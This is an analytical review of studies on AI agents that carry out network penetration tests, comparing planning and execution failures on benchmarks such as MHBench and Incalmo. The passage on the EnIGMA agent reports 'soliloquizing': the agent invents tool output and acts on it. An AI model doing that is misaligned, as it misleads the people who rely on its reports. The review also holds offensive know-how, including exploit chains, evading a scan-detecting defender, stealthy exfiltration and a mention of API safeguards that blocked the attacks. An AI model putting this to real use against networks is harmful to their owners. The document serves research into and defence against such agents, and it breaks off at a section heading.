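*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure for execution, stating that about 19.7% of failures come from errors in calling tools and not from faulty reasoning. The survey covers 81 papers, but its only cited source for this figure is the 2025 paper that introduced VulnBot, an agent that divides an attack among several specialised models. In one place, the survey describes that source as "published ablations".

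They conclude that unreliable tool use is a problem independent of a model's ability. One system's error rate can't show that, because a model that wrote better commands would presumably lower it. They also report the 19.7% without saying what counted as a tool error or how many failures it is based on. Deng and colleagues, who included VulnBot among their five agents, put 26% of failures in their nearest category, but that category also includes missing tools. The two numbers are therefore compatible, though the 19.7% adds little evidence of its own.

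Another failure count in the survey also points towards planning. CVE-Bench is a set of 40 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in web applications. According to He and colleagues, CVE-Bench attributes 55% to 80% of unsuccessful attempts to insufficient exploration. That is difficult to reconcile with the MHBench analysis, in which agents appeared to waste most of their commands on irrelevant actions. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the discrepancy, but the coding rules also treat exploration differently. On MHBench, a command that explores anything outside the reference solution is likely to count as irrelevant.

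### How coding can mislead

The reference solution comes from people who already know the network, but an attacker who doesn't know it has to look in places that turn out to be empty. For example, an office network might have 20 employee computers, only one of which leads to the databases, with no outward sign of which one it is. An attacker who searches them in random order will search 10.5 on average, including the right one. About 90% of the searches will therefore be on computers that a minimal solution never touches, even though the attacker has made no mistakes. The manual check would not necessarily correct this, because its purpose was to find alternative routes that work, not to account for searches that find nothing.

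It is unclear how much this explains the high rates of irrelevant commands. The two networks whose logs Singer and colleagues coded require less searching than this, especially the chain, where each captured host provides the credentials for another. Some searching is unavoidable even in the Equifax copy, because only one of the two web servers holds the credentials and an attacker can't know which. But attacks on services with no exploitable flaw are harder to justify, at least when the agent has already seen evidence that the service isn't vulnerable.

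An error in one category can also cause errors in another. For example, one wrong setting in a scan can hide the only way into the network. If that scan is the second of 100 commands and the agent uses the remaining 98 on dead ends, a coder following the MHBench rules will record one faulty command and 98 irrelevant ones.

Planning errors are less likely to be miscoded as execution errors than the reverse. Pointless password guesses count as irrelevant, which is the right label for a bad decision, and only a badly chosen target is likely to be mistaken for a faulty command. The MHBench rules therefore probably overstate planning errors relative to execution errors.

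Deng and colleagues gave each run only one label to avoid counting the consequences of a mistake repeatedly. This meant their coders had to decide which of several errors was decisive. That choice is debatable when an agent types a scan wrongly and then gives up on the server, because either a better scan or a second attempt would have revealed the flaw.

A run that fails early provides no information about the later stages. Imagine an attack with five stages, each of which the agent passes half the time. Half of all runs fail at the first stage, a quarter at the second, and only about 3% at the fifth. A coder who counted failures would find 16 times as many at the first stage as at the last, although all five are equally difficult. The remedy is to divide the failures at each stage by the number of runs that reached it:

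$$h_k = \frac{f_k}{r_k}$$

Here $f_k$ is the number of runs that failed at stage $k$, and $r_k$ is the number that reached it. In this example, $h_k$ is one half at every stage. But the correction works only if enough runs reach the later stages. Agents that never got past 30% of the states on MHBench produced little evidence about how they would have handled the rest.

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing each stage separately. PentestEval, a benchmark by He and colleagues, divides a penetration test into six stages with 346 tasks. Models averaged 0.41 out of 1 across the stages. They did worst at deciding which attack to make and at writing the code for it, scoring about 0.25 on each. Fully autonomous agents completed fewer than 6% of whole tests. PentestEval scores decisions by how closely the model's ranking of possible attacks matches the correct one, and code by whether it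 works, so the two similar scores don't show that planning and execution are equally weak.

Counts of errors also need a comparison with successful runs. If successful agents run as many irrelevant commands as unsuccessful ones, then irrelevant commands don't explain the failures. Deng and colleagues sampled only failures, and on MHBench the command-line agents succeeded too rarely to offer much of a comparison. Singer and colleagues describe one successful run that included unnecessary actions, in which Incalmo wrote the commands for Sonnet 3.5. The model began by trying to gain administrator rights on its own machine, where it already had them, and took several more unnecessary actions at the end, but it still stole the data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes.

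### What the logs can establish

Because of these problems, a developer can't use an error count to work out how much an agent would improve if its commands always worked. That depends on what the agent would have done next, which the log of a failed run can't contain. A log is better evidence that a particular weakness exists. If an agent finds a password, fails to use it and later searches for it again, it has lost track of information it already had, and a larger set of exploits would not have prevented that. Deng and colleagues' coders put 36 of their 200 runs in this category.

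Logs also contain errors that a score would not reveal. He et al. describe one that the developers of EnIGMA, an agent for capture-the-flag challenges, discovered and named soliloquizing. Instead of running a tool, the agent makes up the output and continues as if it were real. Its later choices may be sensible responses to the results of a scan that never took place. A test that records only success or failure would not distinguish this agent from one that ran the scan and misunderstood the result.

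The evidence also rules out explanations that blame only one skill. On MHBench, the agents implemented most of their relevant commands correctly, so they were not generally incapable of writing the commands they needed. Execution errors may still have caused many of the failures, because a single faulty scan can ruin an attack. On XBOW, PentestGPT's completion rate rose by 11 percentage points once it had better documentation for its tools, so it must often have had a workable idea that it couldn't carry out without that documentation.

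## Experiments in which the model chooses actions and software writes the commands

Researchers can test how an agent would do if its commands always worked by leaving the commands to software. The model only chooses from a short list of actions, such as scanning a network or breaking into a particular host. The simplest of these experiments use a simulated network, where no commands run and a program calculates the result of each action. Singer and colleagues instead used Incalmo, which carries out the model's choices on machines running real software.

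### Choosing actions in a simulated network

*Out of the Cage* (Rigaki, Lukáš and colleagues, 2023) introduced NetSecGame, a simulated company network in which the attacker has five actions: scan a network, find the services on a host, exploit a service, search a host for data, and send the data out. The attacker must specify the details, such as which host to search, and the simulator never lists the valid choices. A settings file gives each type of action a probability of success, so the result doesn't depend on skill at writing commands. After every action, the simulator returns an updated list of the networks, hosts, services and data the attacker has found, and the hosts it controls.

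Rigaki and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two networks in the version of their work they presented at a conference in 2024. The smaller network had five servers and one employee computer, and the larger had five of each. The attacker had to find a particular piece of data and send it to a server outside the network, usually within 60 actions. The addresses and the location of the data changed from run to run, so a model could not succeed by recalling a solution.

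The study's best agent asked the model to list every item it knew about and what it could do with each, and then asked it to choose an action. With GPT-4, this agent won all 30 runs on each network when there was no defender. With GPT-3.5, it won only a third of its runs on the smaller network, while a program that chose actions at random but never repeated one won 55%. GPT-3.5 did worse than this program even though it didn't have to write any commands. Its main fault was repeating actions. The prompt listed recent actions, which suggests that the model was choosing badly more than forgetting. It also named objects it had not found and strayed from the required format, and these failures were closer to execution errors.

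The random program's 55% also shows that the smaller network required little planning. The number of actions is a better guide to GPT-4's ability. A win earned 100 points minus one point per action, so GPT-4's average of 83.1 points means it needed about 17 actions. Eight human experts needed an average of 17.7 in an informal test of 22 sessions.

Other runs included a defender, a program that watched for repeated actions and ended the run if it detected the attacker. On the larger network, GPT-4's win rate fell from 100% to 50% when the defender was present. A program that had learned by trial and error over 50,000 runs won 59% without the defender and 71% with it. GPT-4's 50% comes from only 30 runs, so chance could move it by about 18 points in either direction, but the 21-point gap between the two attackers is probably real. Someone who tested only undefended networks would therefore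 have picked GPT-4 as the better attacker, though it was probably the worse one against a defender. The prompts did not tell GPT-4 to avoid detection, and it sometimes scanned one host after another, which could set off the defender.

Rigaki and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator where the attacker has to work through a chain of ten hosts. In early attempts, the agent stopped searching when it had found every host except the last. The researchers solved this by falsely telling the model that the network had more than 20 computers. GPT-4 then won all ten runs, averaging 31 steps, compared with 22 for the shortest possible solution. Knowing when to stop is part of planning, so the perfect score depended partly on a planning decision the researchers made for the model.

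In some simulators, a program can make all the choices without consulting a model during the attack. In *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (2026), a language model wrote Python attack programs, which then ran on six networks in the NASim simulator. A program that followed the usual stages of an attack and took firewall rules into account succeeded in 94.5% of its runs. It never failed on five of the networks, so it must have succeeded about two-thirds of the time on the sixth. A program that tried everything in turn succeeded in 80% of runs, and its failures came on divided networks where firewalls blocked it. Because programs written in advance did this well, attacking these networks does not require much replanning.

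MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has its own simulator, CyberLayer. Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025), in *OCCULT*, used it as one of three tests of language models' offensive skills, and report that models from the Llama and Mixtral families attacked markedly better than earlier ones. They describe CyberLayer as a high-fidelity simulation, which may require more of a model than choosing from a short list, so the improvement may not come from better planning alone. In another of their tests, DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about offensive techniques. That score measures knowledge an attacker needs both to plan and to write commands, but the questions don't test either skill.

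### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator like NetSecGame supplies working commands and also does most of the state tracking, because it gives the model an accurate, up-to-date list of findings after each action. On a real network, the model would have to extract that list from pages of output and could misread results or lose earlier findings, as many of the agents in Deng and colleagues' sample did.

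This setup also hides some of the decisions. "Exploit this service" is a single action in NetSecGame, whereas a real attacker has to identify the flaw, find an exploit for the exact software version, and decide whether a failure means the exploit was wrong or the service is secure. Connections to captured hosts don't drop unexpectedly. The networks are also small, with ten hosts or fewer in both NetSecGame and the CyberBattleSim test.

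GPT-4's results show that a 2023 model could choose well from a handful of actions when given a reliable summary of the situation. They don't show whether it could have produced that summary itself or kept choosing well on a network of 50 hosts.

### How Incalmo divides the work

Incalmo gives the model a similar list on a real network. Its five high-level actions are to scan a network, move to another host, gain administrator rights on a host, search a host for information, and send data out. For each action, Singer and colleagues wrote a program, called a task agent, that turns the action into commands and runs them. The standard task agents are ordinary software, not language models.

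Three services support the actions. The first keeps a record of the environment and updates it from the output of each command. The second, the attack-graph service, uses that record to work out how the attacker could reach a given host. The third uses parts of MITRE Caldera, an existing toolkit, to keep control of captured hosts and pass commands to them.

The model begins with a description of the actions, a range of addresses and a goal worded the same way for every network. It still has to write some code, replying with a short piece of Python that either requests actions or queries one of the services for information. The model sometimes makes mistakes in this code, and Incalmo then returns an error message so that it can try again.

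Here is what each part takes over from the model:

| Part of Incalmo | What the software settles | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Which scans to run, with which settings, and what the output means | Which machine to scan from, and which part of the network to scan |
| Move to another host | Which flaw or credential to use, and how | Which host to enter, and from where |
| Gain administrator rights | Which flaw to use, and how | On which host, and whether it is necessary |
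| Search for information | Where on the host to look | Which host to search |
| Send data out | The shortest route back to the attacker | Which host to take data from, and when |
| Environment record | Which hosts, services, credentials and access the attacker has | When to consult it |
| Attack-graph service | Which known routes lead to a given host | Whether to ask, and which route to follow |
| Control of captured hosts | How to keep each host available for further commands | Nothing |

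Much of the middle column is command-level execution, but the environment record is state tracking and the attack-graph service does planning. When the model queries the service about a host, the service searches the whole record and returns the possible ways in. The task agents also use the service. The program for moving to another host uses it to find a suitable flaw, and the program for sending data out uses it to find a route. A model would therefore benefit from the service's planning even if it never queried the service itself.

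The Equifax copy shows how much planning the model still has to do. In the successful run with Sonnet 3.5, the model needed six main actions to steal the first database's data. It scanned the outer network, entered a web server, searched it and found 48 sets of credentials, used one of them to enter a database host, searched that host, and sent the data out. It then had to repeat the last three actions for each of the other 47 databases, so the whole attack requires at least 147 high-level actions. Any repetition could go wrong if the model lost its place, but the environment record makes that less likely by showing which hosts the attacker already controls.

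Incalmo therefore resembles an oracle executor with a memory and a limited planner. If a model succeeds with Incalmo and fails without it, any item in the middle column could be the reason.

### The comparison on 40 networks

In the main comparison, from the November 2025 version of their paper, Singer and colleagues used Anthropic's Sonnet 4 both in Incalmo and in agents that work through a command line, so a difference between models can't explain the results. Each system had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each of 40 networks. Success meant taking at least one critical asset, either a file to steal or a host to control.

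By that measure, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, and the best command-line agent succeeded on 3. Incalmo was also fairly reliable. It succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks and in one to four trials on 9 others, which means it succeeded in between 149 and 176 of its 200 trials, or roughly 75% to 88%. The command-line agent succeeded in at most 15 of its 200 trials. Incalmo's successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost less than $15 each in model fees.

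The success rate is much lower if success means taking every critical asset, which Incalmo did on only 9 of the 40 networks. In a generated network with three segments of 11 hosts each, about 7 hosts would hold critical assets, so a run could succeed under the looser definition after taking one of them and missing six. If Incalmo's task agents worked as intended, most of the shortfall came from the model's choices. The experiment can therefore support the claim that Sonnet 4 plans well enough to break into almost any of these networks but rarely well enough to take every critical asset.

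The 40 networks are also less varied than they might seem, because a program generated 30 of them. Singer and colleagues designed the other 10 by hand. The program created two to four segments of 7 to 15 hosts, connected the segments at random, and put goals on 30% of the hosts outside the entry segment. It then worked out a route to each goal and made every step possible with a known flaw or a misconfiguration, such as a readable password. A system that handles one of these 30 networks will probably handle many of the others. The comparison between the two systems is still fair, since both faced the same networks, but Incalmo's result of 37 out of 40 is weak evidence of how often it would succeed on real companies' networks.

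### Earlier versions and other models

Earlier figures for Incalmo are often quoted, and they don't measure the same thing as the 37 of 40:

| Where the figure appears | Networks | Models | With Incalmo | Without Incalmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's undated summary | 10 | 6 | Every goal on 5 networks, some goals on 4 more | One file stolen, on one network |
| Singer and colleagues, May 2025 | 10 | 9 | Every goal on 5 networks, some goals on 4 more | Some goals on one network |
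| Singer and colleagues, November 2025, main comparison | 40 | Sonnet 4 | At least one asset on 37, every asset on 9 | At least one asset on 3 |
| Singer and colleagues, November 2025, comparison of models | 10 | 10 | Success on 6 to 9 networks, depending on the model | Not part of this comparison |

The May version counted a network as fully beaten if any of nine models reached every goal on it in any of five trials, which allowed up to 45 attempts per network. The November figure comes from a single model with five attempts per network, so the drop from 5 of 10 networks fully beaten to 9 of 40 doesn't mean that Incalmo got worse.

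The May version also measured how far the attacks progressed. With Incalmo, the best attempts reached between 48% and 100% of the states in the attack graph, depending on the network, compared with 1% to 30% without it. The difference was greatest in the Equifax copy, where four models reached more than 99% of the 246 states with Incalmo and 0.8%, or about two states, without it. One missed step can block every goal in that network, so the contrast exaggerates how much worse the models were at the individual tasks without Incalmo.

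The ten models in the November comparison ranged from small ones such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4. With Incalmo, each succeeded on between 6 and 9 of 10 networks, a narrow range for models of such different ability. The planning left to the model may be easy enough for a small model. The measure of success may also hide differences, because a model that takes one asset and stops scores the same as one that takes nearly all of them. Detailed results from May give some support to both explanations. On the Colonial Pipeline network, only Haiku 3.5, a small model, captured all the critical hosts in every one of its five trials. In the Equifax copy, Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5 both took some data in every trial, but Gemini 1.5 Pro took all of it most often, in four of its five trials.

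Singer and colleagues also compared small models using Incalmo to large models from the same companies without it. In the May version, the small models did better on 9 of the 10 networks. On one chain network, for example, Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo stole all 25 files, while the larger Sonnet 3.5 stole only one from the command line. The researchers conclude that the abstraction layer and its services matter more than model size.

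That is a fair description of these models on these networks, but the large models had scored close to zero, so a small model needed very little success to beat them. A model's ability may still matter when it works without help. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 3.5 did better than Haiku 3.5 when neither had Incalmo. A more capable model might get past the steps where both failed, and then size would matter a great deal for models working from the command line, even if it made little difference with Incalmo.

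### Planning errors that remained

On the three networks where Incalmo took nothing in November, the model didn't scan again from inside the network. A scan shows only the hosts that the scanning machine can reach, and firewalls usually keep outsiders from reaching the most valuable ones, so even an accurate first scan can miss the host the attacker needs. After capturing a host inside, the attacker has to scan again from there.

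Singer and colleagues had already seen this problem in May, when every model failed on the Enterprise B network. An attacker must scan that network from outside to find the vulnerable web servers, then from inside to find a server that manages the databases. Even the best models never ran the inside scan, and targeted other hosts instead.

These failures were planning errors in the strict sense, because the models chose poorly where to look next. Incalmo's list of actions included scanning and let the model choose which machine to scan from, and the task agents would have run the scan correctly.

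The attack-graph service could not correct it. The service can only suggest routes to hosts in the environment record, and the missing host was not there because nobody had looked for it. The May version also could not reason about segments or about which machines a firewall allows to communicate. Singer and colleagues suggest adding this ability. A service that recognised unexplored segments might well solve these networks, but it would be taking over another planning decision, so the combined system's higher score would not mean that the model had become a better planner.

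The models also tended to stop early. In May, they took some assets but never all of them on 4 of the 10 networks, which Singer and colleagues attribute to the models often stopping after they reached a single goal. In many of these trials, the model could have queried the attack-graph service and found more routes to explore. Stopping early may also explain many of the November networks where Sonnet 4 took only some of the assets. GPT-4 had also stopped too soon in CyberBattleSim, where software likewise handled the execution, until Rigaki and colleagues misled it about the number of computers.

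Singer and colleagues speculate that models stop early because their training data contains few multi-host attacks. The instructions may have contributed too. They called for all the critical data but didn't say how many files there were, so the model had no simple way to check that it had finished. A human tester would have the same difficulty, but a careful one would query the service for remaining routes before giving up. A prompt or checklist can easily correct errors of this kind, so the low rate of full success is less reassuring to a defender than it might seem.

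### Known flaws, prepared tools and missing models

In the May version, Singer and colleagues wrote by hand a library of nine exploits for Incalmo's task agents, which was enough for every network in MHBench. Anthropic acknowledges that the team built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would have to add others to threaten real networks. On a real network, the library would often have no working exploit for the program that moves between hosts, and the model would have to choose another target or method. MHBench seldom tests that kind of planning with Incalmo, because the library covers the flaws that the researchers put in its networks.

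An agent working from the command line without Incalmo had to find or write an exploit for each flaw, while Incalmo already had one that its developers knew would work. Part of the gap between 3 networks and 37 therefore comes from having the right exploit ready. That advantage is realistic for known flaws, but a general collection would contain the exploit an attacker needs less often than a library built for the test.

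None of the networks had defenders. Defenders could matter a lot, since a simple automated one halved GPT-4's win rate on the larger network in Rigaki and colleagues' experiments. The effect would probably be different in size for Incalmo, which uses different actions and models. An abstraction layer could include quieter versions of its actions, and Singer and colleagues mention a stealthy way of sending data out as a possible addition. The model would then have to judge when a quieter action was worth the delay.

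Finally, the tests left out OpenAI's reasoning models because safeguards on the company's API blocked the attacks. They did include some reasoning models from other companies, such as Sonnet 3.7 in its thinking mode and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The omission could affect the command-line results more than those with Incalmo, because agents make more errors at the command line and, in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, reasoning models coped better with a record full of errors.

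More recent models may also need less help than Sonnet 4 did. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), found that the AI of April 2026 made offensive skills available to far more people, including those without special expertise, than the language models of 2025 had. The command-line agent's result of 3 of 40 therefore applies to the models of 2025 and can't be used to estimate how much a current model would gain from Incalmo.

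## Experiments that remove or replace one part of the system

Incalmo gives a model commands that work, a short list of large actions, and services that record findings and suggest routes. Singer and colleagues tested which of these mattered by running ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system and measure what changes. Success again means taking at least one critical asset on a network.

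| Version | Actions the model chose from | Who wrote the commands | Could the model query the services? | Networks with some success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Incalmo | 5 high-level | Software | Yes | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| No high-level actions | 19 low-level | Software, with details from the model | Yes | 0 of 10 with every model |
| Services hidden | 5 high-level | Software | No | 1 to 5 fewer than full Incalmo |
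| All task agents replaced | 5 high-level | Sonnet 3.5 | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| One task agent replaced | 5 high-level | Sonnet 3.5 for one action, software for the rest | Yes | Up to 3 of 3 |

### Ready-made commands without the large actions

In the version without high-level actions, the model had 19 small ones, such as reading a file or using a particular exploit against Apache Struts. Singer and colleagues had already written the commands for these actions, which mirror the library that Incalmo's task agents use to carry out the five large actions. The models therefore had much the same tools as full Incalmo, but none of them took anything on any of the 10 networks.

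Fixing the syntax was therefore not enough. Deng and colleagues found something similar on GOAD, where better tools alone did not improve results, although the same tools added 14 points on XBOW.

Some models did slightly better with an ordinary command line. In the May 2025 version of the study, Sonnet 3.7 in its thinking mode used one to steal 11 of the 25 files in a chain network. In the November version, larger models with a command line succeeded on 2 of the 10 networks. The difference is small, but it counts against the view that faulty commands were the main problem.

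One possible explanation is that small actions require more planning. In the Equifax copy, stolen data has to go from a database host to a web server and then to the attacker. With full Incalmo, the model issues one action for this and software finds the route. With small actions, the model has to arrange each transfer itself, in the right order.

A longer plan is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Suppose each of the six main actions needed to steal data from the first Equifax database takes three small ones, and the model gets each action right 95% of the time in both cases. Its success rate would fall from 74% to 40%. If every model had the usual five attempts on each network, the ten models in the November version failed in all 500 attempts. Even at 75% accuracy per small action, about three of 500 such attempts should have succeeded. This calculation is rough, because failures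 on one network tend to repeat and a model can retry an action, but it suggests that each small action was also harder to get right than a large one, or that something else was stopping the models.

Wrong parameters could have made the small actions harder. A prewritten action fixes the command's name and syntax, but the model still has to choose where to run it and with what parameters. In Singer and colleagues' example of how a developer might add a slower, stealthier way to send data out, the large action needs only the name of the host that holds the data. The small action underneath it needs two machines and two file locations, and it has to run again for each leg of the transfer. The team would count a mistake in one of these parameters as an execution error in its log analysis, so the result doesn't rule out execution errors in general.

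The interface may also have been unfamiliar to the models. Their training data probably included huge numbers of command-line sessions, but these 19 actions were described only in the prompt, which would help explain why the plain command line did better. However, full Incalmo also requires the model to request unfamiliar actions in Python, and even small models could do that. If the interface was the problem, the likely cause is the number of actions and details rather than the use of Python.

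Singer and colleagues conclude that the high-level actions are an important factor in success. The experiment supports that conclusion but doesn't show which feature of those actions matters. The logs might have shown this by distinguishing a model that repeatedly picks the right action with the wrong host from one that never picks the right action, but the November version leaves out the detailed results for brevity.

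### Hiding the services from the model

In another version, the models kept the five large actions but could no longer query the environment record or the attack-graph service. Each model succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

The example Singer and colleagues give is hard to use. In November, they compared GPT-4o mini, which succeeded on three networks without the services, with GPT-4o, which succeeded on eight with them, so both the model and the services changed. In May, they compared GPT-4o mini with and without the services, but said it succeeded on all the networks with them. That can't be right, because every model failed on Enterprise B.

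In the other November results, every model succeeded on at least six networks with full Incalmo, and the services never added more than five. GPT-4o mini must therefore have succeeded on six to eight networks with the services, three to five more than without them.

Adding the services to the 19 small actions did not produce a single success. The services seem to help only when the model also has the large actions, so their measured value depends on whether a researcher adds them before or after the large actions. If GPT-4o mini scored zero with a plain command line, as nearly all the models did in May, averaging over both orders attributes about five networks to the large actions and about two to the services.

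This experiment probably understates how much state tracking matters to an agent at a command line. The task agents could still use both services, so software still found flaws and routes for the model. The model also had much less to keep track of, because Incalmo reports results in a line or so, such as the name of a newly captured host. In a command-line run with Sonnet 4, one command returned over 30,000 characters of file locations. A model that can remember a page of short reports may still lose track of a password in output that long.

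The experiment also removed both services at once, so the loss of one to five networks doesn't show whether the models had needed help with state tracking or with planning. Testing each service separately would have answered that.

### Giving the commands back to the model

In the most direct test of execution, Singer and colleagues kept the planning side of Incalmo unchanged, with Sonnet 3.5 choosing from the same five actions. They replaced the software that carried out those actions with more copies of Sonnet 3.5, one for each type of action. Each copy received a task, such as entering a particular host, and wrote commands until it finished or ran out of turns. The copies could still use Incalmo's software for controlling captured hosts.

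Singer and colleagues tested replacing the task agents on three networks: the Equifax copy, a 25-host star network in which the data requires administrator rights, and Enterprise C, which appears to be the Colonial Pipeline network under a new name. With all five agents replaced, Sonnet 3.5 took no data from any of the networks. With only one replaced, it could succeed on all three, depending on which agent was replaced. They report similar results for Sonnet 4, their best-performing model.

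Sonnet 3.5 succeeded on all three networks when it took over moving to another host. This is surprising because that step often requires an exploit, which is hard to write. Scripted agents still did the scanning, so Sonnet 3.5 probably had accurate information about the flaws it needed to use. Singer and colleagues also saw promise in its scanning, its attempts to gain administrator rights and its transfers of stolen data. They did not include searching a host for information in that list, and they did not explain why.

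So why did the model fail when it handled all five actions, if it could handle most of them separately? Unreliable execution might be enough to explain it. Imagine that Sonnet 3.5 completes any task it receives half the time and never gets a second try, while the scripted agents always succeed. The first Equifax database requires one scan, two moves, two searches and one transfer:

| Tasks that Sonnet 3.5 carries out | Success in one attempt | Success at least once in five |
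|---|---|---|
| The scan | 50% | 97% |
| Both moves | 25% | 76% |
| All six tasks | 1.6% | 7.6% |

An agent that fails half the time would look competent if it replaced one piece of software but hopeless if it replaced all of them. Replacing only one piece is therefore an easy test, especially since success requires only one asset in the best of several attempts.

The limit on interactions probably made the model's execution look worse than it was. To control costs, Singer and colleagues gave each task agent at most 10 interactions per task. When they tested CAI, an open-source attack agent, with Sonnet 4, it used nine commands just to find the outer web servers. Under the limit, an agent would have had one interaction left to look for a flaw. In another run, Sonnet 4 wrote a long exploit for the Struts flaw, but it didn't work, and fixing an exploit like that can easily take more than ten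 tries. A run with a higher limit would show how many of the failures the limit caused.

Three networks are also too few to rank the five actions by difficulty, particularly as some networks don't require all of them. But the difference between succeeding on all three and on none is large, and the model, the list of actions and the goals stayed the same. This is good evidence that poor execution alone was enough to stop these models, even when software had made their planning easier.

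### The condition that is missing

None of these versions perfectly matches the four conditions that would separate planning from execution. The command-line agent is the unaided model. Full Incalmo is close to an oracle executor, but it also helps with planning, and hiding the services removes some of that help. The version with 19 small actions is closer to an oracle executor in one respect, because the model has to plan in small steps, but it can still get the details wrong. When all the task agents are replaced, the model both plans and executes again, though it keeps the short list of actions and the services.

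The models failed when they had ready-made commands without the large actions, and also when they had the large actions but had to carry them out themselves. They therefore needed help with both choosing what to do and carrying it out. This agrees with the logs, which contain both irrelevant and faulty commands, but it doesn't show how much of the original failure came from each weakness.

Singer and colleagues did not test a version with an oracle planner, in which the model would receive the tasks from their reference solution but not the commands. How far it got would have shown whether the command-line agents mainly lacked a plan or would have gained little from a plan alone. The existing results are compatible with either explanation, because in the version where Sonnet 3.5 carried out the tasks, it also chose them.

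### Pairing different planners and executors

Using a stronger or weaker model in one role can partly substitute for the missing condition. In *D-CIPHER*, Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025) built a capture-the-flag agent in which a planner assigns tasks one at a time, and a new executor carries out each task and returns a summary. They tested it on 200 challenges, first with the same model in both roles and then with a weaker executor. For two of the models, they also removed the planner and had a single executor attempt the whole challenge.

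| Planner | Same model as executor | Weaker executor | No planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 13.0% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 6.5% (GPT-4o mini) | 9.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.5% | 5.5% (GPT-4o mini) | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.0% | 0.0% (Llama 3.3 70B) | Not reported |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.5% | 3.0% (Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B) | Not reported |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system solved 12 fewer of the 200 challenges when it had a weaker executor and 10 fewer when it had no planner. With GPT-4o, it solved 8 and 3 fewer, respectively. On these puzzles, the quality of the executor seems to have mattered at least as much as having a separate planner. Removing the planner didn't eliminate planning, though, because the remaining executor had to plan for itself. The Llama pair's score of zero may be weak evidence about hacking ability, since both Llama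 models sometimes formatted tool calls incorrectly.

Udeshi and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the system works best when the two models have comparable abilities. They didn't report results for a weak planner with a strong executor, or for a weak model in both roles, so the table may only show that the system does worse with a weaker executor. Pairing a weak planner with a strong executor would also best show how much a good planner helps.

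*IPIGuard* (2025) tested stronger models in each role, although its agents did ordinary tasks rather than attacks. The paper describes a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B in both roles and no one attacking it, the agent completed 35% of its tasks. Replacing only the planner with OpenAI's o4-mini raised this to 52%. Planning used only about a fifth of the tokens, so this upgrade was fairly cheap. A better executor also helped. When someone was trying to inject instructions and o4-mini was the planner, the agent completed 49% of its tasks with Qwen2.5-7B as the executor, 64% with GPT-4o mini and 73% with GPT-4o.

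Both roles therefore mattered in both studies. The size of each effect depends on which models the researchers swapped, so these figures don't show which role matters more. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* tested all nine planner-executor pairings of three models on 158 difficult web tasks, with five runs of each. Using the same design on MHBench would show whether a model that fails at the command line is held back more by its planning or its execution.

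Several attack studies from 2026 changed only some of these parts. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) compared three versions of an automated penetration tester on three practice machines: the original, one with a model trained to form strategies, and one that also had a model to predict the next step and the tools for it. It didn't test the step model without the strategy model, so the comparison can't show what the step model would contribute alone. *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) compared agents that use language models for both planning and execution with agents that use reinforcement learning for both. Because both roles changed together, the comparison shows which kind of agent does better, but not which role is responsible. One of the three language-model agents used a larger model for planning than for execution, while the other two used the same model for both.

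*Mastermind* (2026), a system for reproducing known software flaws, isolates the planner better by training it and leaving the executors unchanged. Part of any improvement could still come from memory, because the system also records experience from earlier runs. *Cochise* (2026), which describes a test system built around the Cochise agent, has the same problem. Its planner keeps all the long-term information, and each executor ends after one task, so replacing the planner with a stronger model would improve planning and state tracking together.

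### An expert's list of tasks

In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) used something closer to an oracle planner on a real network. They tested an agent on two attacks through a segmented Windows network with no active defender. In the first mode, a penetration-testing expert who had already solved both attacks gave the model an ordered list of tasks and a way to check each one. In the second, the model wrote its own list. In the third, it had only the goal and whatever it could observe. All three modes used the same interface.

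Five language models then read the log of the best run for each combination of model, attack and mode, and each chose the main obstacle. For the first attack, when the tested models had the expert's list, execution received the most votes for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1, and tied with planning for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they had only the goal, planning received the most votes for Sonnet and Gemini and tied for the most for GPT-5.1, while Opus's main problem was failing to change course after an error. This would fit a good plan removing the planning obstacle and exposing problems with execution.

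The second attack did not follow that pattern. Even with the expert's list, planning ranked first for Opus and Sonnet and tied for first for GPT-5.1, and no agent reached the last three of the ten tasks. When the models wrote their own lists, execution ranked first for Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-5.1.

These labels are weaker evidence than success rates would be. Lohrasbi and colleagues say their study does not demonstrate causes, and the judges often disagreed. For example, execution got the most votes for Gemini in the first attack, but only two of the five. The analysis also covers only the best runs, which may have different problems from typical ones.

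The second attack shows that a list of tasks can leave a lot of planning to the model. An expert can tell the agent to recover a credential from a particular machine, but the model still has to decide where to look and what to try if the first search finds nothing.

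## Experiments that supply the plan or track progress for the model

Singer and colleagues never tested a model that was given a correct plan and had only to write the commands. OpenAI came closer to this in 2025, using two cyber ranges, isolated imitations of real networks built for exercises and tests. Later researchers took over smaller parts of the planning by giving the model a list of the steps open to it, a formula for ranking lines of attack, or a lasting record of its tasks and findings.

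### A rough plan, then partial code

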